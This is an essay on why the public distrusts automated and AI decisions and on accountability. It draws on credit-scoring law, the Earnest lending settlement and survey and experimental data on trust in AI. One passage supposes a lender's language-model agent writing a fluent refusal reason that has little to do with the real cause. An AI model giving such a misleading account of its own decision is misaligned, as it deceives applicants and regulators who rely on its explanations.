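# Public distrust of AI decisions and the claim that AI lets elites avoid accountability

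## Automated decisions, trust, legitimacy and accountability

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan, a job interview, parole, an insurance payout or a welfare benefit. Lenders and governments did this with simple rules and scores long before the current wave of AI, and now also use machine learning and language models. Many people distrust the practice, including many who use AI. A common explanation is that officials and executives hand decisions to machines so that nobody has to answer for the results.

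Part of that explanation concerns what particular institutions did and why. It also depends on words that people use loosely. Lechterman (2021) writes in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that no two commentators on AI seem to mean quite the same thing by "accountability". People use "trust", "legitimacy" and even "decision" almost as loosely.

### Rules, scores, models and agents

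A fixed rule is a condition that somebody wrote down, such as "decline anyone under 18". Anyone who has the rule and the application can check the result by hand.

A statistical score combines several facts about a person into one number, usually an estimate of how likely that person is to do something, such as repay a debt. In the simplest version, a scorecard, people choose the facts (x) and the weight of each (w). The score is the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and the lender refuses applicants whose scores fall below a cutoff. People can read the weights in a scorecard, even though those weights may be foolish or unfair.

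Machine-learning models often produce a score too, but a program works out the weights, or something far more complicated than weights, from a large set of past cases. The philosopher Deborah Johnson points out in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (2022) that the programmers of such a model may not know exactly how it arrives at its results.

A language model is a machine-learning model that produces text, and a language-model agent can also take actions through other software over many steps. An agent at a lender could read an application, ask for a missing payslip, refuse the loan and write the refusal letter. The letter might give a fluent reason that has little to do with what caused the refusal.

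### Decision support and automated decisions

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or settles in practice. The definition includes decisions settled in practice because many institutions end the process with an employee who may not be deciding anything. A system provides decision support when it advises a person who keeps the power to decide otherwise.

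In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA computed a score and passed it to a bank, where an employee made the final decision to refuse the loan. European data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". According to Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, companies had generally understood that a human step at the end exempted them from that rule. The Court disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a bank "draws strongly" on it. A poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, and treating the score as mere preparation would have left the agency's part in the refusal outside the law's safeguards.

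The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, whose main duties begin on January 1, 2027, has a wider scope. It covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about lending, jobs, housing, insurance and several other matters. An output does so if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The law therefore covers many of the tools used to support decisions in practice. A general-purpose chatbot can fall outside the law if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids that use.

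The statement that "the algorithm decided" can be true under one law and false under another. Whether it is true in practice depends on how free the employee was to disagree with the algorithm and how often employees did so.

### One loan refusal

The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) reports that the state settled with Earnest Operations, a private student lender, for $2.5 million in July 2025. The settlement document, the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes in unusual detail how a lender rejects applicants. This is the state's account, and Earnest denies the allegations and admitted nothing.

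When someone applied to refinance a student loan with the lender Earnest, software first checked the application against "knockout rules", thresholds that came from Earnest's own policies. Until June 2023, one of these rules declined anyone without at least a green card, before they had submitted a full application. Applicants who passed the rules received a score, which was used to recommend approval or refusal and an interest rate. In the early years, the score came from a scorecard, and people chose its variables and weights based on what they assumed would predict default. Until September 2017, one variable was the average loan default rate associated with the applicant's college. The state alleges that this variable penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants.

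An underwriter, the employee who assesses applications, might then intervene. Officially, only a senior credit officer or a committee could approve an exception to the model's recommendation, but until 2018 underwriters could in practice override it on both approval and price. An underwriter might offer better terms to an applicant who worked at a top law firm, and applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results. Human judgment is proposed as a remedy for automated decisions, but it can also lead to inconsistent treatment.

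The last step was the refusal letter. US law requires a lender to give specific reasons for a refusal, and Earnest's employees chose them from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out educational variables that the models were using, so when the real reason was missing, employees picked another. Earnest later had a model generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce one, an employee with no insight into the model that had declined the application had to determine the reason.

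The deployer is the public body or company that uses a system to make or inform decisions, and the developer is the company that builds the system or the model underneath it. Earnest was both, at least for the models it designed itself, but the two are often separate. In an Austrian case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by another firm, Dun & Bradstreet. The customer had dealt with the phone company, but Dun & Bradstreet held the explanation. If a lender built its process on a language model, the company that trained the model would often be involved too.

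People refused credit in the United States can start with the lender's letter if they want to question the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the federal credit rules, gives lenders 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant of their decision. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official reading of the notice rule, the reasons must be the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If a single factor triggered an automatic refusal, the lender must name it. If the applicant failed at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passed that stage but an underwriter refused them, the reasons must come from what the underwriter reviewed. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

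The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that, in the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court required a description that lets the customer understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The Court suggested that a company might tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must show it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

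Regulators and courts can ask harder questions than an applicant can, but in the United States, which of them will do so is changing. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew its 2022 circular on credit denials based on complex algorithms (*Withdrawn Guidance*). A rule that took effect in July 2026 removed the "effects test" from the federal credit regulation, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley. That test was the basis for challenging a neutral-looking criterion because of its unequal results. Another law firm, Steptoe, expects the legal risk to move to state enforcement and private lawsuits (*CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*).

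States have also met resistance to their AI laws. Colorado passed its new law after a large AI developer sued over the state's earlier one and the US Justice Department joined the challenge (Holland & Knight, 2026). The new law leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general and gives applicants no right to sue under it.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

An applicant trusts a lender if she expects it to treat her competently and fairly without her having to check. The lender is trustworthy if it deserves that expectation. People can trust a lender that is untrustworthy or distrust one that is trustworthy, but distrust of a system that makes bad decisions is correct. If the Massachusetts allegations are true, applicants who assumed that Earnest's models complied with the law trusted something untrustworthy.

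Reliance means using a system, whether or not one trusts it. A student who needs a tuition loan relies on the lender's model even if she distrusts it, particularly if the other lenders use models too. So figures on how many people use AI are weak evidence of how many trust it, and even weaker evidence of how many would want it to judge them.

Someone can expect a model's predictions to be accurate and still expect the company that runs it to use them against her. A survey answer may not show whether the respondent distrusts the model or the company.

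### Perceived and normative legitimacy

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and that they should obey its decisions. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision-maker has that right, whatever people believe. Surveys and experiments can measure only perceived legitimacy, because judging normative legitimacy requires an argument about what gives anyone authority over someone else, and philosophers disagree about that.

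The green-card rule shows how people's view of a decision can differ from whether it is justified. An applicant might have accepted the rule, supposing that a private lender may choose its customers, while the state contends that it violated federal credit law. Someone else might be outraged by a careful, lawful refusal. Legality does not settle whether a decision is justified either, since laws can be unjust.

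Legitimacy also differs from trust. A defendant may accept that a judge has the right to pass sentence but expect the judge to get it wrong. Conversely, a person may expect an automated system to get the answer right but deny that it has the right to decide.

### Accountability

The usual starting point for accountability is a 2007 article about the European Union. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, sets out seven conditions for a relationship to count:

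1. there is an actor and a forum;
2. the actor has an obligation
3. to explain and justify
4. its conduct;
5. the forum can ask questions;
6. the forum can pass judgment;
7. the actor may face consequences.

A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional tribunal, a journalist or a boss. The consequences can be informal, such as public embarrassment, and an ombudsman often gets results without the power to punish anyone. But without some possibility of consequences, the actor is only providing information.

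This definition is deliberately narrow and excludes several things that often pass for accountability. A lender that published its model online would be transparent, which might help a forum, but publication alone would not mean that anyone had questioned or judged the lender. A minister who orders an agency to switch off a system controls the agency but may not have heard any explanation from it. Consulting the public before buying a system is participation, because accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what the actor has already done.

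By this standard, Earnest was accountable to the attorney general, who investigated, reached a view, and obtained money and several years of compliance reports. It was much less accountable to the applicants it refused, who got only a letter that, if the state is right, sometimes gave the wrong reason.

That difference is an example of a general distinction, which Lechterman takes from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, between agent accountability, which people owe to those who gave them their power, and forensic accountability, which means answering for possible wrongs by general moral or legal standards. Lechterman gives the example of the World Bank, which answers closely to the governments that authorize it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. A lender's head of credit may likewise explain every default to the board and never explain a refusal to an applicant. Critics can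 be right to call such a person unaccountable even if the company is also right that it has audits and committees.

Johnson thinks the machine itself cannot be the actor, because an algorithm cannot have obligations, respond to interrogation or face consequences. So the actors have to be the people and organizations that design and use it. Lechterman reports an opposing view from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who hold that an AI can be accountable without being responsible, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Language models have weakened one part of Johnson's argument, because they can answer questions about their output. I think her conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. Accountability exists to restrain power, and deleting a model does little to restrain whoever chose to deploy it.

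Johnson also amends Bovens's definition. On a strict reading, a company that denies owing anyone an explanation has no accountability relationship, so any actor could escape accountability by refusing to recognize the forum. Johnson prefers to treat accountability as a practice that can be more or less developed, and repeated public demands for an explanation can help create the norm that one is due. In much of the argument over AI, people are still trying to establish that norm.

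### Causal responsibility, blame and liability

Causal responsibility means only that someone or something helped bring about an outcome. Earnest's scorecard and the people who chose its weights both helped cause refusals. Blame is the judgment that a person did wrong and deserves reproach for it. Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or bear a penalty.

Any of these can occur without the others. Earnest accepted a legal obligation to pay $2.5 million while denying any wrongdoing. A dog's owner may have to answer for damage the dog does without being to blame for it. Johnson recalls Richard Nixon's line about the Watergate break-in, "I am responsible but not to blame", which had the form of accountability but conceded very little. Under US credit rules, a lender that sends its refusal notices through a third party is not liable for that party's mistakes if it supplied accurate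 information on time and kept reasonable procedures, but a regulator can still ask the lender what happened.

### Elites

Elites are people with authority over large institutions, such as senior officials, executives and the heads of AI companies. Wealth, education or a role in making a decision is not enough on its own to put someone in this group. The Earnest underwriter with the drop-down menu had some power over applicants but could not change the menu, so the term does not apply. It does apply to the executives who could have ordered tests of the models for unequal outcomes.

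Bovens writes that accountability in most public organizations is officially hierarchical. The person at the top answers to the outside world for everything below, takes the blame, and deals with subordinates internally. Critics say automation lets elites keep the authority of that position without answering for what happens below them. The head of an AI company is even further removed, and may never deal with a loan applicant, the lender or the lender's regulator.

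## What surveys show about trust in AI decisions and in those who use them

Most Americans now use AI, but few want it to make important decisions about people. The most detailed figures come from the National AI Opinion Monitor, a series of surveys led by Rutgers University researchers, who surveyed 5,154 US adults online between July 5 and August 1, 2026. The Rutgers report *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 72% of respondents had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024, and 27% used AI every day.

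### AI as the decision-maker

The Rutgers researchers asked about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. For each of these, fewer than one respondent in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI in the decision at all. Some would let AI assist without making the final decision, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. In an earlier survey from the same project, which covered only New Jersey, a similar share, 7% to 9%, would give AI the final decision, according to Rutgers University's *Report Finds Broad Adoption of AI in New Jersey*.

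About a third of Americans would accept AI support for hiring decisions, and fewer than a tenth would accept fully automated ones. But "assist" can also describe an arrangement like SCHUFA's, in which the score almost entirely determined the decision. Someone who approves of AI that assists with loans may be picturing a loan officer who reads the whole file and sometimes disagrees with the software.

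Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), which covered 4,073 adults in September and October 2025, found that comfort with AI depended heavily on its task. Eighty percent were at least somewhat comfortable with AI that finds the fastest way home through traffic, and 71% with AI that recommends movies. The share was 33% for AI that sets the interest rate on a loan and 28% for an algorithm that sets an insurance premium using data from the customer's car. For AI that approves or denies mortgage applications, it was 20%, and 46% were very uncomfortable.

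However, 62% were comfortable with AI that flags possible fraud and freezes accounts if needed. Freezing an account is also a decision about a person, and it is disruptive if the software is wrong. People may accept it because the AI protects their own money, whereas an AI that reviews mortgage applications protects the bank's.

People who believed they had been through an automated credit decision were less hostile than the mortgage figure would suggest. Among them, 37% felt generally positive about the experience, 34% felt negative and 29% had no opinion. Only 16% of Americans thought they had ever encountered such a decision. The true share is almost certainly higher, because lenders have used scores for decades and applicants often can't see what software did. These responses therefore come only from people who noticed the automation, and they may differ from others whom lenders have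 scored.

Many people want a human involved even when they are asked to assume that the AI is more accurate. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by phone between March 19 and 23 and asked them to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely solely on the AI, 14% would rely solely on a human, and 81% wanted both. Brian O'Neill, a Quinnipiac professor who worked on the poll, took this as a sign of distrust in AI. Distrust may be part of the reason, but respondents were not told whether the AI alone was more accurate than the AI and a human together. A patient could reasonably think that two readers will catch more than one would. To isolate distrust, a pollster would have to add that involving a human makes the reading worse.

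In the same poll, 80% of adults said they would be unwilling to have a job in which their direct supervisor was an AI program that assigned their tasks and set their schedule, while 15% said they would be willing. Young people were only slightly more willing, at 18% of those born between 1997 and 2008.

Doubts about AI's competence explain some of this reluctance, but not all of it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from its annual research with Bentley University, reports that Americans have become less likely since 2023 to think AI performs worse than people at driving, giving financial advice or giving medical advice. Opinion on hiring recommendations has barely changed. The AI company Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about 14 workplace tasks and found that people were more willing to accept AI in the tasks they thought it did well. But even for research and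 data analysis, where they rated AI most capable, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work.

AI experts are more hopeful about AI than the public, but they are less hopeful about its effect on criminal justice than on medical care. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, includes a 2024 comparison by the Pew Research Center, which surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 people in the United States who had written for or presented at AI conferences. Among these experts, 84% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of the public. For the criminal justice system, the figures were 32% and 19%.

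### Trust in companies, governments and AI leaders

Someone willing to accept an AI's decision may still distrust the organization that runs it. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, conducted from February 17 to 23, 2026. About six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively. Many people therefore distrust both the companies and one of the main institutions that could hold them to account.

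Quinnipiac asked whether the people or organizations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Only 5% thought so, the same share as a year earlier. Over that year, the share who thought they do not rose from 37% to 47%, while the share who did not know enough to answer fell from 54% to 46%. Negative answers were more common among people who said they knew more about AI. Of those who said they knew a great deal, 64% thought its leaders did not represent their interests, compared with 29% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Unfamiliarity with AI alone is therefore unlikely to explain these answers.

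Anthropic's survey, which the polling company YouGov carried out in November and December 2025, asked whom people trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. AI companies came last at 15%, compared with 43% for independent experts, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 19% for state and local government.

Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) ranks the least trusted institutions in a different order. The polling company's scores are the share of people who think an institution can be trusted to use AI responsibly minus the share who think it cannot. The federal government scored lowest at −28, below Hollywood, social media platforms and news organizations. Law enforcement scored −16, AI companies −14, and banks −7. The two surveys are compatible because using AI responsibly is a different job from deciding how society develops it. An AI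 company might seem better than a government agency at running software and still be the wrong body to decide its own limits.

Young adults also distrust the people in charge of AI companies. The business channel CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab surveyed 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the survey asked "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" and that a majority answered "don't trust" for each of the nine executives listed. The highest share, 81%, distrusted Alex Karp of the data company Palantir, and 69% distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names* adds that Satya Nadella of Microsoft had the best rating, with 35% trusting him and 65% distrusting him.

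Nadella's two figures add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not say that they didn't know. Someone who had never heard of Karp could hardly choose "trust", so the poll probably counts some people who didn't know an executive as distrusting that executive. Quinnipiac's question about interests did let respondents avoid picking a side, and nearly half of them did. The CNBC result is still bad for the executives, since 71% also distrusted Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who is famous.

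Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the executives on the list, wrote in August 2026 that the public's negative view of AI is "fundamentally a crisis of trust", according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). He thinks ordinary people have been suspicious of companies and governments for decades and that AI is only the latest focus of that suspicion. The Morning Consult figures fit this fairly well, because Hollywood and the federal government, which don't specialize in AI, scored worse than the AI companies. But a general, long-standing suspicion alone cannot explain why the share of people answering "do not represent" in Quinnipiac's polls rose by ten points in eleven months.

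### Parties, ages and countries

Republicans in the United States have become more confident in AI than Democrats, reversing the earlier pattern. In Rutgers surveys, the share of Democrats who were confident in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% by summer 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence was 46% both times, so the national figure did not show the shift.

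Pew found a similar shift when it asked about the government. The figures in Gottfried and colleagues' *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) imply that the share of Democrats with "not too much or no confidence" that the government can regulate AI effectively rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026. Among Republicans, it fell from 70% to 61%. The two parties agreed about companies in 2024, but now 65% of Democrats lack confidence in them, compared with 53% of Republicans.

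The most likely reason is that the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in January 2025. If so, people's reported confidence in AI partly reflects their confidence in whoever governs it. It is less clear what they want done. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, shows a wider gap on a different question, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying the government had done too little to regulate AI. Republicans are more confident in AI than Democrats under a Republican administration, but most of them want more regulation than it has delivered.

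Young adults use AI the most but are also the most pessimistic about it. In the Pew survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and older. Yet 48% of the under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 14% expected a positive one. Among the oldest group, 35% expected a negative effect and 21% were not sure. Gallup found that among people aged 18 to 29, the share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share with no trust rose from 29% to 41%.

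Income may matter as much as age. Morning Consult's net trust in AI companies was +11 among people earning $100,000 or more and −22 among those earning under $50,000. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of people in households with incomes above $200,000 thought AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 26% of those in households below $50,000. Richer people have more to gain from a rising stock market and from tools for office work. They can also more easily find another lender or pay for a lawyer when a decision goes against them, though these polls did not measure whether that affects their views.

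Not all groups that use AI heavily view it negatively. Gottfried and colleagues found that Asian Americans, 70% of whom use chatbots, were the only racial or ethnic group in which more people expected AI to benefit them personally (41%) than to harm them (20%). The pattern held after the researchers controlled for gender, age, income and education.

Trust in AI tends to be higher in countries where more employees use it. The *AI Index* includes a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80% of employees regularly used AI at work, and trust was similarly high. In most of North America and Europe, about half regularly used it, and trust was between 40% and 48%. Some of the difference comes from the samples, since the survey was online and the Nigerian respondents were more urban and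 better educated than Nigerians in general. But the researchers report that differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education.

Confidence in one's own government varies even more. Stanford HAI reports that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the comparison. The average was 54%, and Singapore reached 81%. Singaporeans who accept an automated decision may be relying on a trust in regulators that most Americans don't share. A poll cannot establish whether people in either country are right about their government.

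The polling company Ipsos has asked a question that is unusually favorable to AI because it compares machines with people. Respondents say whether they trust AI "to not discriminate or show bias toward any group of people", and then whether they trust people not to do so. In the 2024 figures in the *AI Index*, 54% trusted AI and 45% trusted people. In 2025, when Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries, both figures were 55%. The tie may not mean much, because a ten-point rise in trust in people within a year is surprising and the set of countries has changed over time. In both years, however, at least as many respondents trusted AI as trusted people.

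Someone may think AI is less prejudiced than people and still refuse to let it decide. Most polls about AI decisions do not mention who would otherwise decide, so respondents may compare the AI with an ideal judge or loan officer. The real alternative may be an underwriter who offers better terms to employees of top law firms, as in the Earnest case.

### What wording and sampling do to the answers

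The percentage of people who trust AI depends a great deal on what the pollster meant by trust. YouGov (2026) found in February that 58% of Americans trust AI not much or not at all, and 35% trust it at least a fair amount. A list of polls kept by the campaign group Public Citizen includes one which found that only 2% of US adults fully trust AI to make fair and unbiased decisions. That figure is low in large part because it counts only full trust, and few people would say they fully trust judges, bankers or their own relatives to be unbiased.

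| Poll | What respondents agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A poll listed by Public Citizen | They fully trust AI to make fair and unbiased decisions | 2% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | They can trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time | 21% |
| YouGov | They trust AI at least a fair amount | 35% |
| Rutgers University | They are confident in AI to act in the public interest | 46% |
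| Ipsos, 30 countries, in Stanford HAI | They trust AI not to discriminate | 55% |

Questions about the speed of AI development produce more consistent results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that six in ten registered voters think the use of AI is moving too quickly. The share was 64% in an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), and 71% in a May Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Much of that spread could come from how many people choose "not sure".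 Excluding Pew's unsure respondents would raise its 63% to 75% (63 ÷ 84).

How pollsters find respondents also matters. For a probability sample, they select people at random from a list or a set of phone numbers that covers nearly everyone. Pew, Annenberg and Consumer Reports used panels recruited this way, and Quinnipiac dialed random numbers. For a quota sample, they take volunteers, usually from online panels, until the mix of ages, sexes and regions matches the population. Rutgers and Anthropic used quotas and then weighted the answers to correct for remaining differences.

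For a probability sample, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(D × p(1 − p) ÷ n), where n is the number of respondents, p is the share who gave a particular answer and D adjusts for uneven weighting. Annenberg had 1,320 respondents and a D of 1.67, so a result of 50% has a margin of about 3.5 percentage points. Anthropic reports a margin of only 0.6 points because it surveyed 52,000 people. But this margin covers only random sampling error. If people who join online panels think differently about AI from people who do not, the results will be biased, and a larger sample will not correct that.

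Volunteers for online surveys probably use AI more than the average person, and heavy users tend to view it more favorably, so Rutgers's figure of fewer than one in ten would, if anything, be too high. Consumer Reports' random sample also strongly opposed AI deciding on mortgages, so the main result does not depend on quota sampling. The exact size of the opposition is harder to know, because being "somewhat comfortable" with AI approving mortgages is a weaker commitment than letting it make the final decision unsupervised.

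Even the number of AI users is uncertain. Pew found that 49% of adults ever use chatbots, YouGov that 63% have used AI, and Rutgers that 72% have used at least one major tool. In the Annenberg survey, 79% said they had used or interacted with AI in the past month. These polls measure different things. Interacting with AI, for example, can include reading a summary above some search results. Changes over time within one poll are usually more informative than differences between polls, as long as the pollster asks the question the same way. Pew changed its method in 2026. Before then, it asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they used them.

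### Why use and distrust rise together

The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, shows that the share of Americans who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% between April 2025 and March 2026, while the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

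Trust in AI's output hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, 22% of adults in 2025 and 21% in 2026 said they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. But hostility and expectations of harm have increased. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% to 30% between late 2024 and summer 2026. In Gallup's longer series, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in the past year, but it had been 40% in 2023. Overall opinion of AI has therefore changed little since 2023, despite growing use and a couple of more favorable years in between.

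People who use AI more tend to view it less negatively, although these trends might suggest that using AI makes people dislike it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. If a tenth of the population went from not using AI to using it heavily and adopted the average opinion of heavy users, the national share with a negative view would fall by 0.10 × (54 − 29), or 2.5 points. Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm rose by 11 points instead.

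Either the new users kept their doubts or opinion worsened among people whose habits had not changed, and both are plausible. The first people to adopt a technology tend to be enthusiasts, and Anthropic suggests this may be why the heaviest users in its survey were less worried. People who start later may do so because their employer expects it. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job requires them to use AI, and 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults.

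An employee may rely on a chatbot without trusting it, and worry that her manager will use another AI system to rank her. Katherine Ognyanova, who cowrote the Rutgers report, says people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". People can use AI for any of those reasons without thinking it should decide who gets parole.

In Annenberg's polling, heavy users of AI were much more optimistic than non-users about what it can do for education and medical research, but no more optimistic about what companies will do with their data or jobs. Among heavy users, 44% expected AI to be good for education and skills, compared with 14% of non-users. For medical research, a subject in the center's spring survey, the figures were 72% and 31%. But 69% of heavy users and 68% of non-users expected a negative effect on personal privacy and data security, and 57% of heavy users and 58% of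 non-users expected a negative effect on jobs.

Consumer Reports found the same contrast with a different question. Among people who had used an AI chatbot in the past three months, 47% were very comfortable with AI that gives driving directions, compared with 25% of those who had not. For an algorithm that sets insurance premiums from car data, the figures were 6% and 4%. People who have used a good chatbot have little reason to expect that an insurer's algorithm will treat them well.

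People also encounter more AI that someone else has chosen. Customer service chatbots are the type of AI that Americans most often report encountering at financial companies. Of the 46% who had encountered one, 42% felt negative about the experience and 36% felt positive. A person may enjoy using ChatGPT at home and become angrier about AI every time she has to get past a bank's chatbot to reach an employee. If so, the spread of AI would increase both use and resentment, without one causing the other.

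The public knows little about AI, but this explains its distrust less well than it might seem to. Rutgers respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got an average of 48% right. Daily users got 49%, even though 82% of them said they understood the basics. Using AI every day seems to teach people very little about how it works, so daily users' greater optimism probably does not come from better knowledge. Learning how language models work also seems unlikely to reassure someone who doubts her insurer's motives.

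The surveys cannot show which of these causes matters most. They usually compare separate samples, but Annenberg's panel surveyed the same 1,241 people in spring and summer 2026. The share who expected AI to affect the country badly did not change significantly over those four months, while opposition to new data centers in their own areas rose from 49% to 61%. That opposition is partly about electricity bills and water, and it should not count as evidence that people have lost faith in automated decisions.

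### How close the polls come to the accountability claim

A CBS News (2026) survey with YouGov of 2,064 adults from May 13 to 15 came fairly close to directly testing whether the public believes that officials and companies use AI to avoid answering for decisions. It gave respondents a list of possible reasons why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought that giving themselves more power and replacing human workers were reasons. Smaller majorities accepted more charitable reasons, such as advancing science and medicine and making tasks simpler for people.

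Many Americans are therefore willing to attribute selfish motives to AI companies, but not only selfish ones. The question was about companies that develop and promote AI, and an insurer or parole board that uses it may have other reasons. Wanting power also differs from wanting to avoid blame, since an executive can want power and be happy to take public responsibility for using it. Respondents may also agree with a motive that a pollster reads out even if they would never have thought of it themselves.

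Pollsters have also asked about transparency, which is part of accountability but does not by itself make anyone accountable to the people affected by AI decisions. In Quinnipiac's poll, 76% thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. In the Rutgers survey, 76% or 77%, depending on the case, wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when AI evaluates people or makes decisions about them.

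When Anthropic's respondents picked the three measures that would best ensure that AI is developed in humanity's interest, 47% included legal liability for AI companies that cause harm, more than chose any other measure. In the same question, 29% included independent watchdogs with real power. This is good evidence that many people want AI companies to pay for harm. They might want that because they think the companies currently escape responsibility, or because they think any company should pay for the damage it does. Most people also favor liability for carmakers, so support for liability doesn't show that people think AI was invented to avoid blame.

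A better survey would have separate questions about motive and effect. A respondent may believe that a welfare office bought a system to save money and that nobody there will now explain a refusal. It would be wrong to classify that view as belief in a plot or as a general dislike of AI. The survey would also need questions about the same office before it had the system, because many people have been unable to get an explanation from a human bureaucracy.

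## Why people object to being judged by a machine

People who fail to get a job are often unhappy no matter who rejected them, so a poll about rejections by AI cannot show how much they object to the AI itself. Researchers can measure this with an experiment in which they give randomly chosen groups the same story, change only who made the decision, and compare the reactions.

Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment with 5,000 US adults for the research organization RAND and reported it in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*. Each respondent read two stories. In the first, a very well-qualified job seeker submits a resume and completes a video interview but does not get the job. In the second, a state agency refuses unemployment benefits to an eligible applicant after flagging them as a possible fraudster. For each story, the researchers randomly assigned respondents to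 read that either AI or human staff had assessed the application.

| Share who thought the process | Job, AI | Job, human | Benefits, AI | Benefits, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was unfair | 65% | 23% | 70% | 42% |
| might be inaccurate | 80% | 60% | 72% | 56% |
| was not transparent | 60% | 51% | 60% | 46% |
| might be biased against certain groups | 55% | 53% | 47% | 44% |

The gap in perceived unfairness was 42 percentage points for the job and 28 for the benefits. The benefits gap is somewhat inflated, because people who had already read about AI rejecting the job seeker judged AI more harshly the next time. It was 25 points among those whose first story had a human decision-maker.

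Respondents worried more about accuracy and transparency when AI made the decision, but hardly more about bias. When Treyger and colleagues later asked whether humans or AI generally make less biased decisions, most of those with an opinion chose AI. So most people who thought the AI process was unfair probably didn't think it was more biased than a human would be.

### Visible errors

Algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described in 2015, means preferring a human judge to an algorithm that performs as well or better. According to Treyger and colleagues' summary of this research, people become less willing to choose an algorithm once they learn that it is imperfect, even when it outperforms humans at the task.

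The opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, is to prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. Logg, Minson and Moore published evidence of it in 2019, and Treyger and colleagues cite their work as a sign that people can also overestimate how well AI performs.

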